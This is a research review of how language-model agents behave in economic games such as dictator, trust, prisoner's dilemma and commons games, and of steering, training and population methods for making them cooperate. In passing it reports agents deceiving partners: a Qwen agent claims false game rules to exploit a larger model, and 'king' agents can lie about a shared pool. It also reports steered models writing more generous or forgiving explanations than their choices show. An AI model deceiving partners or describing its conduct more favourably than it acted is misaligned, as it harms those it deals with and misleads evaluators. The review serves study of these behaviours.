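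### Is the model's generosity an impulse?

Zhang and colleagues also checked when each feature was active in other tasks. One set of tasks needed quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive or whether a sentence contained a stereotype. The other needed several steps of reasoning, such as school maths problems. They labelled 327 features as belonging mainly to the quick tasks and 328 to the multi-step ones.

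The deliberative features influenced giving much more than the quick-judgement features did. Under the generous prompt, patching the deliberative features with their selfish values lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Patching the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random sample of the unlabelled features lowered it by 0.6 points.

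Features that promoted words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly deliberative, while those that promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal" included both deliberative and non-deliberative ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may depend more on deliberation than self-interest does, as in theories that people need self-control to overcome selfish impulses. This seems to contradict Rand and his colleagues' proposal that people are generous on impulse and selfish when they calculate.

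The evidence for this is thin. The deliberative features account for much of the difference between a generous and a selfish answer, but they could push giving in either direction, so this does not show that deliberation makes the model generous. The deliberative tasks also involved much more arithmetic than the quick ones. A feature that represents "half" or "zero" would be active in maths problems and would affect how the model divides $100, whether or not it had anything to do with careful thought. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that the labels do not show that the model has two ways of thinking, as people are said to. The model also had to answer with a number straight away, so it could not deliberate in writing.

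### Steering without a persona

Patching requires a recording from a matching prompt, which a developer will not usually have. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the 655 labelled features into a steering vector that works without one. For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the change in its strength from the selfish prompt to the generous one, and added up the results within each layer to get a vector f. While the model runs on a new prompt, software changes its activations h at each layer to:

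h′ = h + αf

Here α is the strength of the steering and is unrelated to the α of inequity aversion. Setting it to 1 adds the recorded difference between generous and selfish, and setting it to −1 subtracts that difference. When the prompt contained no persona, raising α moved the model's gifts towards an equal split and lowering it moved them towards zero.

The vector came entirely from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with an α of 1 and 2.8% with an α of −1. Positive steering also raised contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game. It doesn't simply make the model answer with larger numbers, because it barely changed the answers to three trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat costs $10 more and the two together cost $12.

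However, two of the results are hard to explain as greater concern for others. As a responder in the ultimatum game, the model demanded more under positive steering, whereas a responder who cared more about the proposer, or about the total, would accept less. Zhang and colleagues also tried dictator games in which the recipient got only a quarter of what the model gave up. Every dollar given lowers the total by 75 cents, so a higher λ is a reason to give less. Positive steering still raised giving.

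Both results make sense if the vector pushes the model towards equal splits. This could reflect a dislike of inequality, or only a stronger tendency to answer "50" when a prompt asks for a division of $100. The trick questions cannot rule out the second explanation, because each has a correct answer, and the model may give that answer too high a probability for the vector to change it. A harder test would be a question with no correct answer and nobody to help, such as how to divide 100 stickers between two boxes.

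### Generous words and generous choices

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a steering vector for altruism from everyday situations instead of a game. They gave Qwen 2.5-7B, another small downloadable model, 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity and helping co-workers. The model answered each dilemma under instructions to be altruistic and under instructions not to be. To get the "persona vector", they averaged the activations at one layer over each kind of answer and took the difference, without using an autoencoder.

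Adding this vector, multiplied by three, raised the average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. This is better evidence of a general tendency than the transfer between games in Llama, because the dilemmas were not about dividing $100. An average gift above $50 suggests that the vector does more than encourage equal splits.

But subtracting the vector did not reliably make Qwen selfish. Subtracting a small amount slightly reduced its generosity, while subtracting more than twice the vector increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along separate directions inside the model rather than being opposites. Strong steering also made the model less coherent, and at the extremes it sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the larger offers could be partly a malfunction. Llama's vector worked in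 both directions, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues built it from a direct contrast between generosity and selfishness in the game. Llama also gave nearly half without steering, so its giving had much more room to decrease than Qwen's.

Sun and Zhang found that steering could change the model's words more than its behaviour. In one game, the model decided how much to pay someone it had earlier caused to lose $100. As the steering increased from zero to its maximum, the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1-mini gave the responses tripled, but the payments rose by only half.

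In trust games with a partner who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector produced answers that GPT-4.1-mini rated as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended small, careful amounts of around $30. An evaluator who read only these explanations would have concluded that the steering was working, which is a good reason to judge a steered agent by its choices.

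The researchers also made a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions of its partner's behavior more than the ordinary altruism vector did. If inequity-averse agents defect only out of mistrust, a designer could help more by raising their expectations of others than by making them more generous. Those expectations would still have to be accurate, since an agent that is too trusting will lose points to a partner that defects.

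### Is steering better than a good prompt?

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. The study used personas, worked examples, autoencoder features and a probe. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations, in this case whether the agent will accept an offer in the ultimatum game. The formula's weights form a direction, which researchers can add to the activations to steer the model.

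With no intervention, the agents accepted offers of about 30 tokens or more out of 100. A persona that described them as altruistic lowered this threshold to 10. The probe could set it at chosen points between 30 and 60. Fan and colleagues also put six worked examples with some reasoning in the prompt and varied how many of the imaginary responders accepted. This moved the threshold gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens, so they concluded that good prompting is competitive with steering for altruism.

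Fan and colleagues' measure of altruism is questionable. They counted accepting a low offer as altruistic, but a player who cares only about her own money would accept it too. Zhang and colleagues' generous vector made Llama demand more as a responder, so this measure would count it as reducing altruism. Fan and colleagues compared how well each method could change a threshold for accepting money, and prompting did well at that.

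Steering had a clearer advantage over prompting in their test of risk-taking, where agents chose between a certain 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a larger prize or nothing. Without intervention, the agents gambled once the prize reached about 125 tokens. Describing them as "barely" inclined to take risks had no effect, while "slightly" made them gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the certain 50 even if they won. Changing the strength of the autoencoder features gave results in between. A developer who wants an agent to be somewhat more generous might have the same problem with the wording of a prompt, although the worked examples show that prompts can also have gradual effects.

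### How far do these results carry?

Transfer between games shows that Llama uses some of the same internal features in several of them, so a designer can affect many decisions with one intervention. The transfer does not establish a general disposition to help, because every game used a short prompt about dividing money and asked for a single number. A rule such as "share equally" would produce generous choices in most of these games, but it would be of little use to an agent deciding whether to warn a competitor about a security flaw or spend an hour checking a colleague's work.

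To test for a disposition, researchers could derive a vector from one kind of situation and apply it in another where an equal split is impossible or unhelpful. Sun and Zhang's use of moral dilemmas goes partway toward such a test. Varying the cost and benefit of helping would also show whether the agent weighs them, as Andreoni and Miller's students did.

The patching experiment is good evidence that particular features influence the choices of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It probably also shows that a model's generosity can be studied through its internals as well as its behavior. It cannot show that other models have the same features or that steering would work as well on them. Qwen is about the same size, yet it gave $15 where Llama gave about $46, and it responded differently to negative steering.

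The steering studies did not test whether steering works on reasoning models. Llama answered immediately after the steered activations, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words first. Steering could influence all of that reasoning, or the model could work through the payoffs and still conclude that it should defect. The studies also did not test steering against an explicit instruction to maximise points, the condition under which newer models defected almost every time.

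## Can training make prosocial behaviour last?

A steering vector affects a model only while software keeps adding it to the model's activations, and a persona works only while it stays in the prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, so the effects remain when the prompt changes. They may not last, however, because later training changes the same weights, and a new instruction or a hostile partner can create a situation that the original training didn't cover.

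Developers can train a social preference in two ways. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they earn a high score, called the reward. In a game, the reward is normally the agent's own payoff, but a developer can replace it with a utility that includes other players' payoffs. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer works out which choice would maximise that utility and trains the model to give that choice. With either method, the agent learns behaviour that did well in training, and this behaviour may follow a simpler rule than maximising the utility.

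### Guilt and envy as rewards

Researchers tried this on simpler agents before they tried it on language models. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality to the rewards of small neural networks that played video games in groups of five. Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but players in a video game earn points at different moments. An agent that had just eaten an apple would seem to be ahead of everyone, even if they had all eaten one a second earlier. The researchers therefore compared smoothed payoffs, which count recent points more than old ones:

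e(now) = d · e(one step ago) + r

Here r is what the player earns at this step and d is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old points fade. If d is 0.9 and two players take turns eating one apple per step, their smoothed payoffs settle at about 5.3 and 4.7, so they count as nearly equal. In a game with N players, each agent's reward at each step is then:

u = r − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

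The sums run over the other players j. Hughes and colleagues call the α term envy and the β term guilt, although both are only deductions from a score. Their best results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. That β is small compared with Fehr and Schmidt's values, but it applies to smoothed payoffs, which build up over time. With a d of 0.9, an agent that keeps earning 1 point more per step than everyone else has a smoothed lead of 10, so a β of 0.05 lowers its reward by half a point per step.

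In the game Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply. Somebody has to leave the apples to clean, and the others benefit without helping. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to solve this problem. In groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty most quickly by cleaning, which lets apples grow for the others. Envy didn't help, because an agent that is behind can fine the others, but this does not make cleaning more rewarding.

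In the game Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once a patch is bare, so agents cooperate by harvesting less rather than by doing extra work. Guilt helped only a little, because its penalty depended on the rapidly changing layout of the apples and gave agents a noisy signal about when to stop. Envy worked much better. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, and agents with the envy term learned to fine those who were taking the most. One envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing, but the group lost a great deal of its earnings to fines.

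Timing explains much of this. Overeating brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two. Guilt and envy penalties arrive during the overeating, and delaying them eliminated the benefit. The same preference can therefore succeed or fail depending on how easily the agent can learn to act on it.

### Moral rewards for a language model

A language model starts with habits learned from human writing, so a reward has to change existing behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One moral reward was rule-based and penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The other was welfare-based and equalled the sum of both players' payoffs. For comparison, they trained a selfish agent on its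 own payoff.

These two rewards differ in how they guide behaviour towards a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating always raises the total by 1 point, so an agent trained on the total should cooperate whatever its partner does. The rule-based reward neither penalises nor rewards defecting against a defector, so it favours neither choice.

Some of the strategies the agents learned carried over to four other two-player games. However, the agents behaved differently when Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions. An agent that had learned only about payoffs would have chosen the same action under its new label, so the training must have tied some of the agents' behaviour to the labels.

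*MoralReason* (2025) found that reinforcement learning towards utilitarian or rule-based ethics shifted a model's answers to dilemmas unlike those in its training. Training towards virtue ethics had little effect, apparently because the model already tended to answer that way. Answers to dilemmas are weaker evidence of prosocial behaviour than choices in games, since Sun and Zhang's steered models often sounded more generous than they acted.

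### Reciprocity from self-interest

Most developers do not train agents on moral rewards, so it matters how ordinary training affects cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own payoffs against copies of themselves. Every model family became greedy in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models earned more before training than constant defectors would, but training removed this advantage. This supports the suggestion that training on scores could have made newer models less cooperative, though these models were trained on game payoffs rather than scores for solving maths problems.

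Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round, two players divide 10 coins. Each gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all 10, they get 5 each and average 27.5 points per player. If they honestly reveal their hands and give every coin to whoever values it more, they average 50.

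To get cooperation from self-interested agents, the researchers adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely according to its advantage, A, which is how much better the agent did afterwards than it did on average in similar games. Advantage Alignment adds another term:

credit = A + b · P · B

B is the partner's advantage from the same round, P is a weighted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, and b sets the strength of the added term. Training reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well (P is positive) and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly (P is negative). A partner that responds to its own payoffs then does better by treating the agent well.

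This resembles Rabin's model of intentions, but Rabin's player values returning kindness for its own sake. Advantage Alignment trains an agent to increase its own payoff over the whole game, so the agent learns reciprocity as a strategy rather than a social preference. The agent's behaviour in the final round of a game whose length both players know would test the difference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* drew a similar distinction from endgame behaviour.

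Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in this way eight times per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with each other, punished a defection, and returned to cooperation when the partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points per round when playing each other. That average includes two runs in which the agents ended up greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every run.

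The method may depend heavily on the model. When the researchers used the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They trained a separate agent for each game and did not report testing whether an agent trained on one game would cooperate in another.

### Teaching a preference by example

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to make two agents from GPT-4o. The "rational" agent was supposed to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" agent was based on Alger and Weibull's Homo moralis, with half its weight on what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Each agent learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The examples included the calculation as well as the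 answer.

Before training, GPT-4o cooperated almost every time, except when it moved second against a defector, and it hardly reacted to the payoffs. It also cooperated at a high rate whether the prompt described the rational or the moral character. Comparing these prompts with training gives training an advantage, because the prompts contained no calculations or examples, and Fan and colleagues found that worked examples in a prompt can shift an agent's behaviour considerably.

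After training, the moral agent returned a first player's cooperation 89% of the time, and the rational agent never did. The moral agent also responded to payoffs in at least one case where GPT-4o did not. It always returned cooperation in five of the six test games, but did so only 32% of the time in the sixth. Mutual cooperation in that game gave each player 45 points, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. If everyone defected after a cooperative first move, players would average 50 points over the two roles, so a player following the Homo moralis formula should defect. However, such a player should also defect in a similar game where mutual cooperation gave each player 55 points, and the moral agent always cooperated there.

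The rational agent made a more serious mistake. It always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs implied that in the first of these games cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. The agent was prosocially irrational in the strictest sense, because it was trained to be selfish but helped its partner by misapplying that goal.

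The table shows how the agents did in two games that were not in their training.

| | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returned money | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offered an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepted the least equal offer | 54% | 0% | 2% |

In the trust game, a selfish player should never return money, but the rational agent did so more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, the least equal offer gave the responder 15 points and refusing it gave 10, so the rational agent should always have accepted. Lu and colleagues note that a Homo moralis player would also accept any offer. Training made both agents refuse the 15-point offer more often than GPT-4o had. The two agents behave differently from each other in new games, but they don't reliably follow the preferences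 they were trained on.

The researchers also asked the agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The moral agent was about equally willing to buy such a car whether it imagined riding with a relative (66 out of 100) or a co-worker (67). The rational agent's willingness was 20 with a relative and 87.5 with a co-worker. The agent was a passenger in both cases, so a purely selfish buyer should have rejected the car each time, although Lu and colleagues interpret the result as self-interest.

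### Later training and new instructions

None of these four studies tested whether prosocial behaviour survives later training on an ordinary task reward. Tennant and colleagues came closest, but they trained in the opposite order, first making an agent selfish and then giving it a moral reward. The moral reward changed the agent's strategy, so selfish training can be undone, and moral training may be just as easy to undo.

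Piche and colleagues' results suggest that whether cooperation lasts depends on the agent's partners. Training models on their own payoff removed their existing cooperation when they played against copies that were becoming greedy too. But when the researchers trained a new agent on its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because cooperating increased its payoff. Cooperation that increases an agent's payoff should therefore be easier to preserve through later training than generosity that reduces it. This remains a prediction, since the researchers did not train the Advantage Alignment agents any further.

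Studies have only partly tested whether trained cooperation survives selfish instructions. Tennant and colleagues asked agents to get the highest score, and Piche and colleagues told agents to maximise their points when dividing items. Agents can learn to cooperate under such prompts, but because the prompts were present during training, the agents may have learned that cooperating is how to score well. A stricter test would train an agent under a neutral prompt and then tell it to care only about itself. That instruction could have a large effect, since personas strongly changed how much Llama gave.

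Lu and colleagues varied the instructions in a game where two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. One prompt stressed long-run profit and the other suggested undercutting the rival. The moral agent's prices changed least between the two prompts and GPT-4o's changed most. This is some evidence of stability, but the prices do not fit Homo moralis preferences. A seller with those preferences considers which price would be best if its rival charged it too, which is the monopoly price of 1.93. The moral agents charged less than the other agents, and under the competitive prompt they often went slightly below the Nash equilibrium price of 1.47. Customers benefited, but the Homo moralis formula gives them no weight.

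### Partners that exploit generosity

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but made models easier to exploit. Piche and colleagues measured this directly in Trust-and-Split by pairing agents they had trained on three different objectives. The table gives the average points per round.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent earns | Partner earns | Total |
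|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Group total | Group total | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Group total | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Group total | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Agents trained on the group total did best with each other and worst with a selfish partner. Even with a selfish partner, the pair earned 12 points more than when an Advantage Alignment agent met the same kind of partner, so this isn't a failure by the agents' own standard. The problem comes later, because a partner that keeps learning has no reason to stop exploiting them. Advantage Alignment agents protected themselves much better, but they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, which is another sign that they had not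 learned to care about their partners.

Hughes and colleagues found the same problem with guilt. Agents with the guilt term sustained cooperation only when the whole group had it, and the researchers call these agents "quite exploitable".

Larger models can be exploited too. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent to maximise its own payoff against a fixed copy of gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, set to low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit it. In some rounds the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and gpt-oss-120B accepted this. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that agents trained on hidden-role games became better at predicting others' decisions, and learned to sway votes when the reward reflected their influence on the vote.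 Reinforcement learning can evidently improve an agent's social skills without making it more considerate.

### Longer tasks

Piche and colleagues' games lasted 10 rounds. Lu and colleagues' pricing games lasted 300, with up to 100 rounds of past prices and profits in the prompt. But the researchers ran only three games for each pairing and prompt, and compared the agents mainly by the last 20 rounds. None of their games of that length required an agent to give up its own payoff to help its partner.

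A longer task also gives the agent a longer history to read, which can itself reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports this effect in many language models, though some were unaffected. With a history length of 80, the unaffected models scored 0.50 on a measure of how forward-looking their reasoning was, while the affected models scored 0.34. An agent that focuses on old defections may keep retaliating after its partner is willing to cooperate again.

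*CoopShift* (2026) compares saved versions of the same models from before and after the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and concludes that this later training makes the loss of cooperation worse. The training did not target cooperation, so a model trained specifically to reciprocate might do better. But an agent that cooperates reliably for 10 rounds could still stop cooperating as its record of past rounds grows.

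## Does prosocial behaviour survive in a population of agents?

An agent that cooperates reliably can still disappear if people keep replacing it with agents that earn more. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of competition. It assumes that players of different types meet in pairs, and that types with higher average payoffs become more common, whether through births, imitation or replacement. Because a type's spread depends on its payoffs rather than its utility, concern for others helps a type spread only if it also raises that type's average payoff.

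In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose players meet at random and a share x of them always cooperate, while the rest always defect. A cooperator earns 2x on average, and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Cooperators earn 1 point less whatever the value of x, so they die out even if they start as 99% of the population. Players with a prosociality weight, λ, above 1 would also die out, because they cooperate with everyone.

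### Recognising defectors

Now suppose that a cooperator recognises a defector with probability r and then defects too, and that she never mistakes another cooperator for a defector. The average payoffs become:

cooperator: 2x + r(1 − x)

defector: x(3 − 2r) + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x − 2rx

Each time a cooperator recognises a defector, she gets 1 point instead of nothing, and the defector gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperators do at least as well as defectors when r(1 + x) is at least 1, which means:

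r ≥ 1/(1 + x)

If half the population cooperates, cooperators have to recognise at least two thirds of the defectors they meet:

| Chance of recognising a defector (r) | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The r that cooperators need depends on the starting mix. When almost everyone cooperates, an r just above 1/2 is enough to keep defectors out, but a few cooperators among many defectors need an r close to 1 to spread. With an r of 0.8, cooperators spread if they start above 25% of the population and die out if they start below it. If cooperators also mistake each other for defectors with probability m, r has to be at least (1 + mx)/(1 + x). At an even mix, an m of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.73.

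The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people recognise one another in this way. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating will not cheat even when nobody could find out. This costs her money, but if other people can tell from her face and voice that she is honest, they will enter ventures with her that they would not risk with a selfish person. For this to work, the signs of guilt or sympathy must be hard to fake.

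Frank did not expect honest people to take over completely, because checking a partner takes effort. In the dilemma above, recognising defectors earns a cooperator an extra r(1 − x) points. If r is 0.8 and checking loses the cooperator 0.1 points, checking raises its score only while defectors make up more than 12.5% of the population. Below that, cooperators score higher by trusting everyone, and defectors can increase again.

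Economists have generalised the argument to other preferences. Werner Güth's 1995 paper *An evolutionary approach to explaining cooperative behavior by reciprocal incentives* used the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine what people choose, their choices determine what they earn, and their earnings determine which preferences spread. For example, an ultimatum-game responder who dislikes being behind, with an α of 1, refuses any share below a third. If proposers know this, they offer her a third, while they offer a selfish responder almost nothing. If proposers cannot tell the two apart, both responders receive the same offers, and she loses money whenever she refuses one.

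In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved general results of this kind for players who meet at random. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game's payoffs, which means mutual defection.

A language-model agent's expressions of guilt or sympathy are poor evidence in Frank's sense, because a selfish agent can easily write the same words, while past behaviour is harder to fake.

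### Generations of agents with a track record

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether populations of agents would learn to cooperate from such records. Their agents played a donor game, in which one member of each pair can give up some resources and the other receives twice that amount. Twelve agents running on the same model played 12 rounds, and no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. Before giving, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

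After each game, the six richest agents survived into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own modified versions of those strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for 10 generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Indirect reciprocity means helping people because they have helped others. In the simplest theory, it keeps out defectors if qb > c, where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. Here b is twice c, so q must be above 1/2. A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma above also loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, which is why r has the same threshold when nearly everyone cooperates.

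Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became clearly more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial cooperation, as the calculation above would predict, but five runs are too few to establish this. Donations by GPT-4o agents declined over the generations, and in several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations cooperation rose at first and then collapsed.

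Records seemed to matter, since Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared when donors saw one step of history instead of three. A longer history may help donors distinguish a stingy recipient from one who refused to help somebody stingy. If donors punish both, agents who enforce the norm damage their own reputations.

When there are no defectors, donors who help everybody earn as much as donors who check records, so they can become common. Defectors can then invade. A high-λ agent that always helps could therefore weaken the cooperation around it, even though it never harms anyone directly.

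Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Populations of Claude agents did somewhat better with this option, and populations of Gemini agents did much worse. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%.

It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen merely because each model tends to make strategies more generous, or less generous, when it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

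A later experiment on a different task suggests that rewriting could have a large effect. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrite the system prompts of agents that solved arithmetic problems. In a control condition, software replaced agents at random, so there was no selection. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. This increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the donor game had no random-replacement control.

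The prompt in the donor game also told every agent to maximise its own resources. The reciprocity that survived in the successful Claude runs was therefore a profitable strategy, and it need not have involved any concern for others.

### Leaving bad partners

Agents that can choose their partners have another defence against defectors. Suppose cooperators meet a cooperator with probability p and defectors meet one with probability q. Cooperators then earn 2p even if they never retaliate, while defectors earn 1 + 2q, so cooperators do better if p exceeds q by more than 1/2. Cutting ties with defectors raises p and lowers q, producing the kind of assortment that Alger and Weibull found could make moral preferences stable.

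Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet around this idea in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They gave 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini either prosocial or self-interested starting preferences. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner with a score between −1 and 1, and a similar judgement of its own reputation. It then decided whether to stay connected to the partner and whether to gossip about it.

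The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about how to divide the proceeds. The table gives the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
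| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The increase from 0.19 to 0.85 in the energy-saving programme is therefore a difference between agents with and without RepuNet, not growth within one population. The only downside for agents of taking part was an inconvenience described in the prompt. The prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence because defecting earned more points, and the difference between agents with and without RepuNet was even larger.

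These results do not show how much cutting ties contributed, because Ren and colleagues did not test a version in which agents formed reputations but could not cut ties. In the full system, cooperators formed clusters and isolated agents with poor reputations, as the theory predicts. But writing about its own reputation might also lead an agent to behave well, even if no other agent would cut ties with it.

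Gossip had little effect, perhaps because about 90% of it was positive. Praise can help an agent find good partners, but it does not directly identify defectors. The experiment also did not replace low-earning agents, so it shows that existing agents changed their behaviour, but not that cooperative types would outcompete others for survival.

### Sharing a resource with a defector

Agents that share a resource may be unable to leave a defector or to retaliate without hurting everyone else. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied this situation with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for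 good.

The group can safely catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back, because overfishing reduces what it can catch in later months. Surviving the full 12 months therefore requires planning and restraint, but it does not show that the agents care about others.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested used up the resource within the first two months on average. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs across the lake and two mathematically equivalent situations about grazing sheep and pollution. Many of the failures may have been planning errors. When the researchers asked models, without any group discussion, how much they would take, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Discussion helped the more successful models, which overused the resource by 22%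 without it.

The researchers also added a sentence to the agents' memories to tell them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This increased survival by four months on average. They call this universalisation, and it resembles the reasoning of Alger and Weibull's Homo moralis. However, the sentence gave the agents the safe limit, so they may have done better simply because they no longer had to calculate it.

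To test whether cooperation could withstand a defector, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months, then added a newcomer prompted to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15), and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the change in survival.

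In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. If they had retaliated by catching more fish, the lake would have emptied sooner. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator can defect against one partner without affecting anyone else, so recognising a defector is much more useful there.

Mixing models can also help. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, which did badly at the task, in groups with DeepSeek-V3, a model that did well. They report that high-performing models can lead weaker ones to behave more like them. If weaker models fail mostly because they plan badly, advice from a stronger model could help them without making them less selfish.

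Several later models do well in an easier game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of money that doubled each round up to a limit of $120. GPT-5, o3 and three older models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, but o4-mini did so in only 40% of runs. Overuse was less tempting than in GovSim because the agents also received points for what they left in the pool. Taking $3 earned an agent 1 point but reduced its points from the remainder by 0.75.

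Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" moved after seeing what the others had taken, and a "king" could also take everything that was left. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate fell by an average of 53% with a boss, 77% with a king, and 87% with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5's groups always survived with a boss but never with an ordinary king.

The king ran on the same model as the other agents, so a model's good behaviour among equals did not predict how it would behave with more power. The effect varied between models, and GPT-4o's groups always survived under an ordinary king.

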